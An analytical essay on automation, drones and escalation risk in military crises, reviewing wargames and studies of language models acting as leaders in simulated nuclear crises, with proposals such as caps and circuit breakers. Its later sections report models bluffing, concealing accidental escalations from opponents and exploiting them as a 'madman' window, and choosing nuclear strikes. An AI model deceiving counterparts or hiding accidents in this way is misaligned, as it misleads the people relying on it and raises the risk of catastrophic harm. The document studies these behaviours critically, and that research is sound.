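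Both sides can face this pressure to automate even if neither wants an automated war. If Belmark keeps people in the loop, Aran can safely do the same, but Aran can't tell whether Belmark does. The difference may be a single software setting, which satellites can't photograph and Belmark could change in the first minute of a fight.

The pressure can also spread to nuclear forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that leaders may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning, or authorise commanders in advance to launch on their own. Haste would also push them towards intuitive judgements when they most needed to deliberate.

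Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that states will go that far. Armed forces want weapons that work, and AI is hard to test thoroughly. War plans already allow for conventional defeat, so a fast defeat need not undermine nuclear deterrence. These are good reasons to expect caution over nuclear weapons, but they apply much less to drones or to ships' guns, which commanders have allowed to fire automatically for decades because the alternative was losing the ship.

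### What people do after losing a drone

Unmanned forces might still make crises safer, because nobody dies when a drone is lost. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

A single pair of incidents can't show that the crew made the difference, so Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, staged the same crisis several times and changed only the aircraft. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Half of the participants had worked in air defence or with drones. Each team acted as American military planners in a dispute between two invented countries, Katunia and the US ally Dakastan. After Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, the team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

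Four teams lost an unmanned Predator drone. Three lost a similar aircraft with a crew of four, all of whom were killed.

| Recommendation or concern | Four teams that lost a drone | Three teams that lost a crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Military operation to recover the wreckage or bodies | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Worry that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
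| Wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

Teams that lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill. They still wanted to discourage further attacks, and chose measures such as a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts or a show of force. Teams that lost a crew thought these measures were too weak.

Only seven teams took part, but the split is unlikely to be chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were always going to recommend strikes, random assignment would have had a 1 in 35 chance of putting all three in the crewed group. In a survey, 158 US military officers also preferred a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

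The design has other limits. The players were American, faced no live opponent and were not politicians, who might worry more about voters. They also considered only one loss at a time. One drone team threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a harsher response.

### The case that drones make crises worse

The main objection is that moral hazard may affect what people do before a drone is lost. They may take bigger risks because someone or something else will bear the consequences. A government may send a drone where it would not send a pilot, and the other side may shoot at a drone when it would not shoot at a pilot. Dizikes (2025) notes in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory. When three Russian fighters entered Estonian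 airspace in September 2025, however, they intercepted the jets but did not shoot them down. Lin-Greenberg himself found in another wargame that leaders might be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones.

The Forge, an Australian military journal, argues from several real cases that unmanned systems make escalation more likely. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone, apparently expecting little reaction. President Trump ordered a strike, cancelled it less than an hour before it was due and approved a cyberattack instead. The case supports both sides of the argument. Iran probably took the risk because the aircraft had no crew, but Trump also cited the lack of a crew as a reason for restraint.

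A second case began in February 2018, when an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel. Israel shot it down and bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus until Russia stepped in. The exchange started with a drone, which supports the argument in The Forge. But Israel was retaliating for an incursion, a situation that Lin-Greenberg's main experiment did not test. The largest round of strikes also followed the loss of a crewed aircraft, as his theory would predict.

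Whether drones reduce the danger depends on how many more incidents they cause. Suppose two countries would have two shootdowns a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 20 per cent chance of leading to serious retaliation. The chance of at least one such retaliation in a year is 36 per cent. If drones cut the chance per incident to 2 per cent but raise the number of incidents to 10, the yearly chance falls to 18 per cent. With 30 incidents it rises to 45 per cent. The break-even point is about 22 incidents. Nobody has good figures for any real pair of rivals, so this calculation can't yet show whether drones reduce the danger.

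### When systems react before people do

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) examined what might happen if unmanned systems could also choose when to fire. Its wargame was set in a future where China dominates East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it. All of them have AI and autonomous weapons. Players could choose how autonomous their own systems were, and they used these settings to signal resolve, somewhat as a government might by raising its alert level.

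The speed of these systems led to escalation that no player had intended. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. It also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than unmanned ones. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that this is because an enemy has less to fear from destroying a drone if it expects little or no retaliation.

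RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) is an interview with Yuna Wong, the lead author. She and her colleagues had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without people caring much. In the game, however, the fighting spread until it killed people, which "really raised the temperature" and changed the course of the game.

The game shows a plausible way for machine speed to cause escalation. But it was one exploratory game with no comparison group, so it can't show that the same players would have escalated less with slower weapons, or how often this would happen in practice.

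The two wargames' results are compatible because Lin-Greenberg gave people half an hour to think about a loss that had already happened, while RAND allowed systems to react before people could. Lin-Greenberg's players showed restraint because of their own judgement about what a drone was worth, and an automated system would apply that judgement only if someone had written it into the firing rules.

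Machine speed could also reduce the safety that drones provide, because people may die before commanders can stop an exchange. Suppose Aran's and Belmark's systems destroy one target every 30 seconds in the strait, and one target in 20 has people on board. The chance that anyone has died is about 10 per cent if commanders stop the exchange after one minute, and 64 per cent if they need 10 minutes. By then the leaders may be deciding how to respond to a sunken ship. In Lin-Greenberg's game, all three teams that lost a crew chose to strike.

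### Not knowing how a rival uses AI

A third experiment tested whether uncertainty about an enemy's AI makes people more aggressive. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave 29 players the role of Green, a nuclear-armed state defending a small ally against another nuclear power, Purple. All the players had at least 10 years of national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the players were split into two groups, and only one group knew how much AI Purple used. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which the designers had scripted to become steadily more violent.

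In the first round, before any fighting, players chose from 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures. The groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of measures they chose or in how forceful these were. But the group that was unsure about Purple's AI put more effort into diplomacy, partly to learn more about that AI.

Purple then attacked the ally's bases. In the third round, it used conventional weapons against Green's satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Both groups kept their response below the nuclear level, but this time their responses differed significantly. Players who knew about Purple's AI preferred limited strikes, while the others hit back harder, hoping that a show of force would end the crisis.

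CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to be stabilising as destabilising, and criticises warnings of flash wars for relying on untested scenarios. The criticism is fair, but the CSIS experiment doesn't test those scenarios either, because it varied what people knew about a rival's software and no weapon in the game fired by itself. Its findings of no difference are also weak evidence, because with about 15 people in each group it would probably not have detected even a gap of 20 against 50 per cent.

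### Johnson's model of inadvertent escalation

A conventional clash becomes far more dangerous if it threatens nuclear forces. CSIS, for example, warns that disabling an enemy's sensors could trigger a "dead hand", a system for automated nuclear retaliation. The attacker may not expect this, since the two sides can interpret the same strike very differently.

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side crosses a line that it considers unimportant but the other considers important. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) distinguishes it from accidental escalation, such as an unauthorised launch, and from catalytic escalation, which a third party sets off. Johnson's model adapts the work of the political scientist Barry Posen, who traced inadvertent escalation to the security dilemma, the fog of war and offensive military doctrine.

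A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to make itself safer make its rival less safe. Suppose Aran buys AI that tracks Belmark's truck-mounted conventional missiles. Belmark's nuclear missiles travel on similar trucks, so its leaders have to assume that Aran can track those too. Dependence on digital networks makes the dilemma worse, because either side could attack first and disable the networks that the other's military relies on.

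AI can help staff sort through information in the fog of war, but it also helps an enemy produce false information. Johnson expects that leaders who face too much unreliable data and too little time will fall back on mental shortcuts and imagine a surprise attack where there is none.

Offensive doctrine adds to the danger because it favours early strikes on the enemy's radars, command posts and air defences. Johnson's main example is a war between the United States and China. American doctrine favours such targets, and China's nuclear and conventional missile forces are closely mixed, so a strike meant to win a conventional battle could look like an attempt to disarm China. Psychologists have found that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, which suggests that leaders already losing would be the most likely to gamble.

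The model helps identify where a crisis might go wrong, but it doesn't estimate how likely any of this is. Johnson acknowledges that the effect of modern disinformation on a nuclear crisis is untested. The CSIS results also suggest that uncertainty can either calm a crisis or escalate it, since it made players more diplomatic before the fighting and more forceful once the fighting had become serious.

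### Strikes on systems that serve both kinds of force

Many radars, satellites and communication links serve nuclear and conventional forces at once. Suppose Belmark's leaders begin a conventional war thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that Aran is about to launch a nuclear first strike. They believe an attacker preparing such a strike would destroy any given shared system 90 per cent of the time, while an attacker fighting only a conventional war would do so 30 per cent of the time. If they treat the losses as independent, each one triples the odds they assign to a nuclear first strike.

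| Shared systems that Belmark has lost | Estimated chance that a nuclear first strike is coming |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 45% |

The losses are probably not independent, because a planner of conventional strikes who targets one shared radar is likely to target the others too. If Aran always destroyed all four or none, the estimate should stay at 3 per cent. But frightened officers may treat each further loss as new evidence, and automated targeting could destroy all four within an hour. Software that ranks targets by their value in the conventional battle would not exclude the radars unless someone had put them off limits.

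Separate systems for nuclear and conventional forces would make such strikes rarer, but each one more alarming. If a conventional attacker had only a 1 per cent chance of hitting a radar used solely for nuclear warning, a single hit would raise Belmark's estimate from 1 to 48 per cent.

Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukrainian drones carried out a real attack of this kind in May 2024, damaging an early-warning radar at Armavir. But Russia had no reason to fear a nuclear first strike from Ukraine, either then or during the raid on its bombers a year later.

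### Lost communications

When a headquarters stops communicating, the silence alone doesn't show whether it has been jammed or destroyed. Suppose Aran jams the radio network that controls Belmark's coastal drones. If the same network carries orders to Belmark's nuclear missile brigades, Belmark's leaders may be able to reach only half of the brigades. They would not know whether the other half still existed, and might feel pressure to use the missiles they could still command before losing those too.

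The commanders at the other end would be equally uncertain. Perimeter's requirement for signs of a nuclear explosion helps prevent a loss of communications alone from being mistaken for a nuclear attack. It protects less well against the same mistake during heavy conventional bombing, which can cut communications and shake the ground at the same time.

Some of the CSIS players feared that cutting a rival's communications would also leave its AI giving advice based on outdated information. If Aran pulled its ships back after jamming Belmark's network, Belmark's software might still show them advancing.

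### Third parties posing as the enemy

Johnson gives the example of a third party that attacks a nuclear command network while disguised as the victim's main rival. The victim mistakes the attack for the start of a first strike and prepares to respond. The attacker could be a third country or a terrorist group, and it might hope to weaken one of the two states or might not understand what it was setting off.

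Automation makes the trick easier because the third party has to deceive a sensor or a classifier instead of a cabinet, and because the response may come before anyone can investigate. Tracing a cyberattack to its source often takes weeks, but a coastal battery might have eight seconds to respond. In the crisis between Aran and Belmark, the Aranese drone drifted over the shore after losing its navigation signal. A third party could have jammed that signal, and both sides' automated defences would have behaved the same way.

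False information can also influence the public. After a terrorist attack in Indian-controlled Kashmir in 2019, fake images spread on social media during an Indian election campaign and added to the calls for retaliation against Pakistan. But the attack was real, and the Indian government had its own reasons to respond. In 2018, Hawaii residents received a mistaken phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile, which caused public confusion but no military action. These cases make it plausible that a third party could worsen a crisis by spreading false information, but they fall far short of showing that one could start a nuclear war. Anyone who tried would also risk suffering the war's effects.

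### The nuclear firebreak

A firebreak is a strip of cleared land that stops a fire from spreading. Strategists use the word for the widely shared belief that any use of nuclear weapons is different in kind from even very heavy conventional fighting. The strategist Bernard Brodie observed in 1965 that this belief had tended to strengthen over time.

The evidence since then is mostly encouraging. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and Russia and Pakistan both held back in 2025 after attacks on parts of their nuclear forces or related sites. The CSIS players did not use nuclear weapons even after losing radars and satellites. In the cyber wargame by Schneider and colleagues, no team chose a nuclear attack unless it had a weapon that might stop the enemy from retaliating. However, Johnson notes that recent research questions how firmly the public opposes nuclear use.

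The firebreak should therefore keep most conventional clashes, including automated ones, from turning nuclear, provided that people make the nuclear decision. It works less well if leaders wrongly believe that the enemy has already crossed it or is about to. The CSIS players did not face this doubt, because they were told that the weapons that hit their radars were conventional. Real leaders would have to work out whether the weapons were conventional using whatever sensors they had left.

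## How AI models behave in simulated crises

In the wargames described so far, people played the leaders. Researchers have also run simulations in which large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the leaders on both sides. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published the best known of these in February 2026. He is concerned that armed forces already use language models to advise decision-makers. He does not expect the models to control nuclear weapons, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes him as saying that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos".

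### Payne's nuclear crisis game

*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) describes 21 games in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear states. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. Over 329 turns, the models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning.

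On every turn, a model assessed the situation, including how honest its opponent had been, and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (its signal) and chose what it would really do (its action). Both sides moved at the same time, so neither saw the other's choice first.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through protests, conventional attacks and nuclear threats to an all-out attack on the enemy's cities. The side with the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game at once. Every action at the nuclear level, including a threat, also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that made it one to three steps more violent. Only the side that had the accident knew that the escalation was unintended.

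The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level.

| Level reached or passed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear threat or display | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear strike | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of a limited strike in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. This figure made headlines, but it probably overstates how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon, because it counts every step from a limited strike upward and two of the higher steps are only threats to attack cities.

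Counting results per game also makes them look more alarming than counting them per decision. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose actions at this level no more than 11 per cent of the time. The average game lasted about 16 turns, and a model with an 11 per cent chance on each turn would reach this level at least once in 85 per cent of games of that length.

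The critique's main complaint is that Payne's totals include the accidents, which could only make an action more violent. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of limited strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once. Jacobs's press article, *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, described the accidents as cases where the models went beyond what their own reasoning called for, although Payne's program had generated them at random.

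### Threats, credibility and concessions

Threats seldom made an opponent back down. The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after only 18 per cent of actions at the level of a limited strike or higher. Of the models' 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", 27 per cent led the opponent to de-escalate on the next turn.

Payne concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The numbers support a weaker claim, because the 73 per cent of threats that did not produce compliance include cases where the opponent carried on as before. Most of the threats, 241 of 285, also came from one model, GPT-5.2. It often failed to carry them out, and its opponents increasingly discounted them in their written reasoning.

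He also argues that a conflict can move faster when each side finds the other credible. This is plausible, since a leader who is sure that a threat is real may act first. The evidence is the three games in which a model played itself, and only one of them supports the claim. In that game, two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, went nuclear on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as highly but played 40 turns without going beyond the mildest nuclear threat, and two copies of Gemini reached the nuclear level on the first turn even though they distrusted each other.

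Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and the models chose none of them in about 650 decisions. When they de-escalated, they did so only by attacking less. The most accommodating option they chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did 7 per cent of the time.

Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but his rules gave the models little reason to concede. The side that acted less aggressively lost territory, and the briefings included warnings that a state that backed down would lose its allies or its standing. Another rule rewarded nuclear use. Until one side had reached the level of a limited nuclear strike, a threat against cities won no more territory than a milder nuclear threat, so a limited strike made later threats more effective.

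### Games built on fear of a first strike

One of the seven scenarios closely resembles Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. According to the briefing, the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike, the side that struck first would probably survive, and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. Two of the three all-out wars happened in this scenario, both between Gemini and GPT-5.2, on turns 4 and 5.

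In the game that ended on turn 4, Gemini attacked deliberately. Its written reasoning noted that GPT-5.2 had announced a "final nuclear warning" on three consecutive turns while gradually stepping up its nuclear attacks. Gemini treated the warnings as cover for a larger strike and concluded that it was running out of time to pre-empt that strike. In this example of the cycle of fear, warnings that might have deterred an attack became a reason to launch one.

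The same briefing did not always lead to war. Claude, playing against Gemini, began by returning its forces to their original positions. It reasoned that its intelligence reports were only moderately reliable and that acting on a mistake could start the exchange it was trying to prevent. Three turns later, it suggested that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones. After Gemini de-escalated, Claude gradually increased the pressure and won.

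The attacks in this scenario are weak evidence that the models are generally ready to strike first, because their briefing reported with "high confidence" that an attack on them was coming. Even Schelling's calculating players attack if they think an attack on them is likely enough.

A more serious problem is that the game had no real second strike. An all-out attack could win so much territory that the game ended before the victim had another turn. Under the rules, mutual destruction happened only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. The game therefore can't show whether the threat of retaliation would have deterred the models.

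### Deadlines

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, when the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited strike in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. If deadlines had no effect, a difference this large would occur about three times in 1,000. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with a deadline. The average violence of Claude's and Gemini's actions was nearly the same in both kinds of game.

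In one game over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn. Its reasoning described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but the alternative as "certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the accompanying stories, some of which threatened the state's survival. Game theory also offers a simple explanation, which is that nobody can retaliate after a known final turn, so deterrence stops working and a losing player has good reason to gamble. Real crises have no final turn, but the decision time after a nuclear warning is similar because a leader who waits too long may lose the means to respond. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, quoted by Jacobs, says military planners may have stronger reasons to rely on AI when time is extremely short.

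The deadline games also show that a record of restraint can badly mislead opponents. Claude and Gemini usually predicted their opponents' moves fairly well, but both expected restraint from GPT-5.2 just before it escalated, because it had been restrained until then. Gemini even considered that repeated bluffs might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

### Accidents that looked deliberate

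There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games. After each one, the game prompted the side responsible to consider telling its opponent that it was an accident, but no model ever told its opponent. Some models tried to take advantage of the accident instead. After one accident, GPT-5.2's reasoning described a "madman" window, in which the opponent might believe GPT-5.2 was willing to take unpredictable risks.

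The models also tended to treat an opponent's accident as deliberate aggression. Payne compares this with the common human error of explaining others' actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances. In this game, though, suspicion was often reasonable because the models bluffed so much.

Suppose one in ten of Belmark's nuclear-level actions is an accident. If Belmark deliberately exceeds its announced intentions only 5 per cent of the time, accidents alone explain about two-thirds of the cases in which it exceeds them. If it does so deliberately 60 per cent of the time, which is roughly how often Claude's most violent actions exceeded its signals, accidents alone explain only 6 per cent. Aran would then be right to assume that Belmark had acted deliberately, and Belmark would struggle to convince it otherwise after a real accident.

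### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested more models on a simpler task. CSIS built the benchmark with Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of which concern escalation in a crisis. The others cover arms control, whether to seek nuclear weapons, and how to stop other states from getting them.

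Each question asks what a real state should do and offers a fixed list of answers. For escalation, the options are to avoid escalating, to threaten or use conventional force, and to threaten or use nuclear force. Varying the state and the wording produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order. The questions have no right answers, so the benchmark measures what models tend to choose and how consistently.

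| Model | Escalation prompts with the same answer in all five runs | Prompts with a nuclear option in some runs but not others |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |

The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers on escalation. Almost all of these answers were threats. Claude never chose nuclear use. Gemini chose it most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but also chose not to escalate in 58 per cent.

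This looks very different from Payne's 95 per cent, partly because small chances add up over a game. If two players each had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, at least one of them would do so in 48 per cent of 16-turn games. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the benchmark's design, which has no opponent, no score and no history of broken promises, and in which a model loses nothing by declining to escalate. Newer versions of Claude and Gemini could explain some of the difference, but GPT-5.2 took part in both studies.

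The models' choices depended more on which state they were advising than on the wording of the prompt. On average, they chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was significant for only three models. Some differences between states may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use and China promises not to use nuclear weapons first.

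The fixed list of options may leave out what a model would otherwise suggest. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. In those 12 answers, they mostly combined existing options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models are more or less aggressive than people.

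### Earlier and later experiments

In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented nations. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. The full paper, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, also describes arms races between the models and justifications for attack based on deterrence and first strikes.

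Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame with no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers changed with the details of the scenario. This is a more informative comparison than one between the 95 per cent figure and human games with different rules.

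Newer models produce much more coherent strategy. In Payne's games, Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low but escalated further than it had signaled at the nuclear level. Its opponents never adapted to this pattern. The benchmark's repeated runs show that consistency has not improved as much. All three companies have released stronger models since Payne's study, and these may behave differently.

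Later simulations suggest that the design of a game strongly affects how models behave. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, describes hundreds of runs of more realistic conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Keay gave the model military doctrine and historical cases, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. A side tended to use nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the conventional war, and usually kept their use limited. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining after severe damage.

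League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected AI players to escalate a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. The players avoided war in the first version of the game, and again in a second version that gave one state new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in a third version, in which one state was told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and they say they don't know which difference from Payne's game mattered.

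### Why the models escalate

Researchers offer three main explanations for the models' behaviour. Payne traces much of it to the models themselves. He suggests that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from training in which people rated its answers. On his account, that training sets a high threshold for violence that enough pressure can overcome. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point to the texts that models learn from. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve far more than how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect that the cause is the goals a game gives its players.

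The evidence suggests that behaviour depends on both the situation and the model. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in different games without any change in its training. But models also differ when the situation is the same. In Payne's scenario about a test of alliances, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond the mildest nuclear threat. On the benchmark, models that answered identical questions differed nearly threefold.

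League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying only whether the game sets a goal and whether it offers a list of moves. This would help to separate the effects of the rules from those of the model. Repeating the same game would not, because any bias from its rules would recur in every run. They also warn that models may reproduce actual history. In their Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened.

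### Advice to leaders and rules for weapons

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide data about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. That makes the games poor forecasts of a war between human leaders, but they can still be used to study what a model would advise. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, says that AI could recommend nuclear options to a president and identify targets that other weapons have already destroyed. The president would then be choosing among options that software had shaped.

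For an AI model used as an adviser, inconsistency may matter as much as aggression. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a staff that asks once will probably not see that advice, but there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of five officers asking separately will. Language can matter too. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

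None of these experiments shows how leaders would respond to the models' advice. Leaders might dismiss it, or automation bias might lead them to accept it too readily. The models also faced no consequences for their choices, and Zhao suggests that they may not understand "stakes" as people do. Human players in a wargame at least know what the destruction of a city would mean.

The results provide little evidence about weapons that fire by a fixed rule. A coastal battery's contribution to the loop gain depends on equipment and rules that engineers can test directly, not on judgments about an enemy's credibility or responses to a deadline in a briefing. Payne's games also advanced in turns, so they can't show how many exchanges would happen before people could intervene.

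Researchers could learn more about the cycle of fear from these games by measuring reaction slopes, or how much a model's response rises as its opponent's moves become more threatening. They could give a model the same crisis many times, making the opponent's last move slightly more threatening each time. Payne's percentages measure how often an opponent de-escalated, but not how strongly one side's actions affected the other's.

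If a government let a language model's assessment of a crisis set the alert level of its automated weapons, the model's advice could affect whether those weapons fired. The weapons would follow their rule exactly, but the model might assess the same crisis differently if someone asked it again.

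## Ways to interrupt a cycle

In the crisis over the strait, Aran lost a drone by accident, and within four minutes Belmark had lost a nuclear early-warning radar. The radar might have survived if Belmark's battery had waited longer before firing, or if the two duty officers had phoned each other instead of their superiors. Waiting longer slows the cycle, and a phone call can remove a reason for the next strike. Such measures also differ in their drawbacks and in whether the other side can verify them.

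### Caps and circuit breakers

The most direct way to interrupt a cycle is to limit what a system may fire without a new human decision. Suppose Aran's launchers respond to half of the strikes against them by firing three missiles, while Belmark's batteries respond to every strike by firing one. Aran then fires an average of 1.5 missiles per strike and Belmark fires one, so the loop gain is 1.5 and exchanges tend to grow.

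A cap limits the number of missiles in each reply. A circuit breaker forces a pause once the fighting reaches a set level, which gives staff a chance to cancel replies.

| Measure | Aran's replies per strike | Belmark's replies per strike | Loop gain | Average total strikes after one mistake by Aran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | No finite average |
| Aran caps each reply at two missiles | 1 | 1 | 1 | No finite average |
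| Aran caps each reply at one missile | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Pause, but nobody cancels anything | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | No finite average |
| Pause, and Aran's staff cancel 40% of replies | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 20 |
| Pause, and both staffs cancel 40% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 3.5 |

A pause by itself only delays the next round. To bring the gain below 1, Aran's staff would have to cancel more than a third of its replies, or both staffs would each have to cancel more than about 18 per cent.

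Aran can adopt the cap without Belmark's agreement, but it would fire fewer missiles in response to a real attack. It gives up the least by capping only its fire on launchers and radars and continuing to intercept incoming missiles automatically, since interception adds almost nothing to the gain.

A fixed allowance of automatic replies is stricter. If Aran's system could fire only six before a person had to authorise more, a mistaken strike by Aran would lead to at most seven strikes from each side, whatever the gain. But an allowance can run out, unlike a cap on each reply. An enemy that learned the number could use up the allowance with cheap decoys and then attack.

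The Arms Control Association suggests talks on automated "firebreaks" in nuclear command systems. These firebreaks would block any AI-enabled action that leads towards nuclear use.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton at the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law have proposed the most detailed plan for a military circuit breaker. States would agree on an "escalation metric" based on signs such as growth in the number of combatants, new fronts and new kinds of weapon. A treaty would require a breaker in every autonomous weapon and in software that advises commanders. If the metric rose too fast, all these systems would pause or scale back offensive action, but surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

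The metric is the weakest part of the plan. Both sides would have to calculate roughly the same number from different and possibly jammed sensors. An aggressor could also keep its attack just below the threshold, or seize an island and then trip the breaker to force the defender to stop. Brown, Gould and Hamilton would let defenders respond in proportion, but they accept that a defender might lose some battles in exchange for a lower risk of a wider war. They cite the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban as a precedent, but the comparison is loose because inspectors can test a chemical sample far more easily than they can establish what a weapon's software will do.

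### Pausing alone

Without a treaty, a state that pauses risks further fire from its enemy. Suppose a strike has just hit Aran, a state with 20 launchers. If this is the start of a real attack, Aran will lose 10 of them by pausing for 10 minutes. If it is a mistake, firing back will start a fight in which Aran loses all 20. Aran can expect to lose fewer launchers by pausing if the chance of a mistake is above one in three.

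If Aran had spread out its launchers so that it would lose only four by pausing, pausing would be better at any chance above one in six. The objection that a one-sided pause invites attack is therefore strong for exposed forces but much weaker for dispersed ones. It is also weaker early in a crisis, when a lone strike is more likely to be a mistake than in the middle of a war.

### More time to decide

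Requiring human approval slows each reply and lets a person refuse it. But a person who has two minutes to decide and trusts the machine might reject only one reply in 20, which would lower a gain of 1.5 to about 1.43. The share of replies that people reject therefore matters more than whether a person must formally approve them.

The same problem affects nuclear decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) points out that it is unclear what human control means if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they have no choice but to rely on them.

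Training can make approval more useful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz reports research with Lauren Kahn which found that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it. An army could test its crews by feeding false attacks into exercises and counting how many they reject. Crews also need evidence that doesn't come from the system they are checking, and the system should hold fire if nobody answers. These measures cost money and slow the response somewhat. The other side may see that a command post has a crew, but it can't see how carefully the crew checks its screens.

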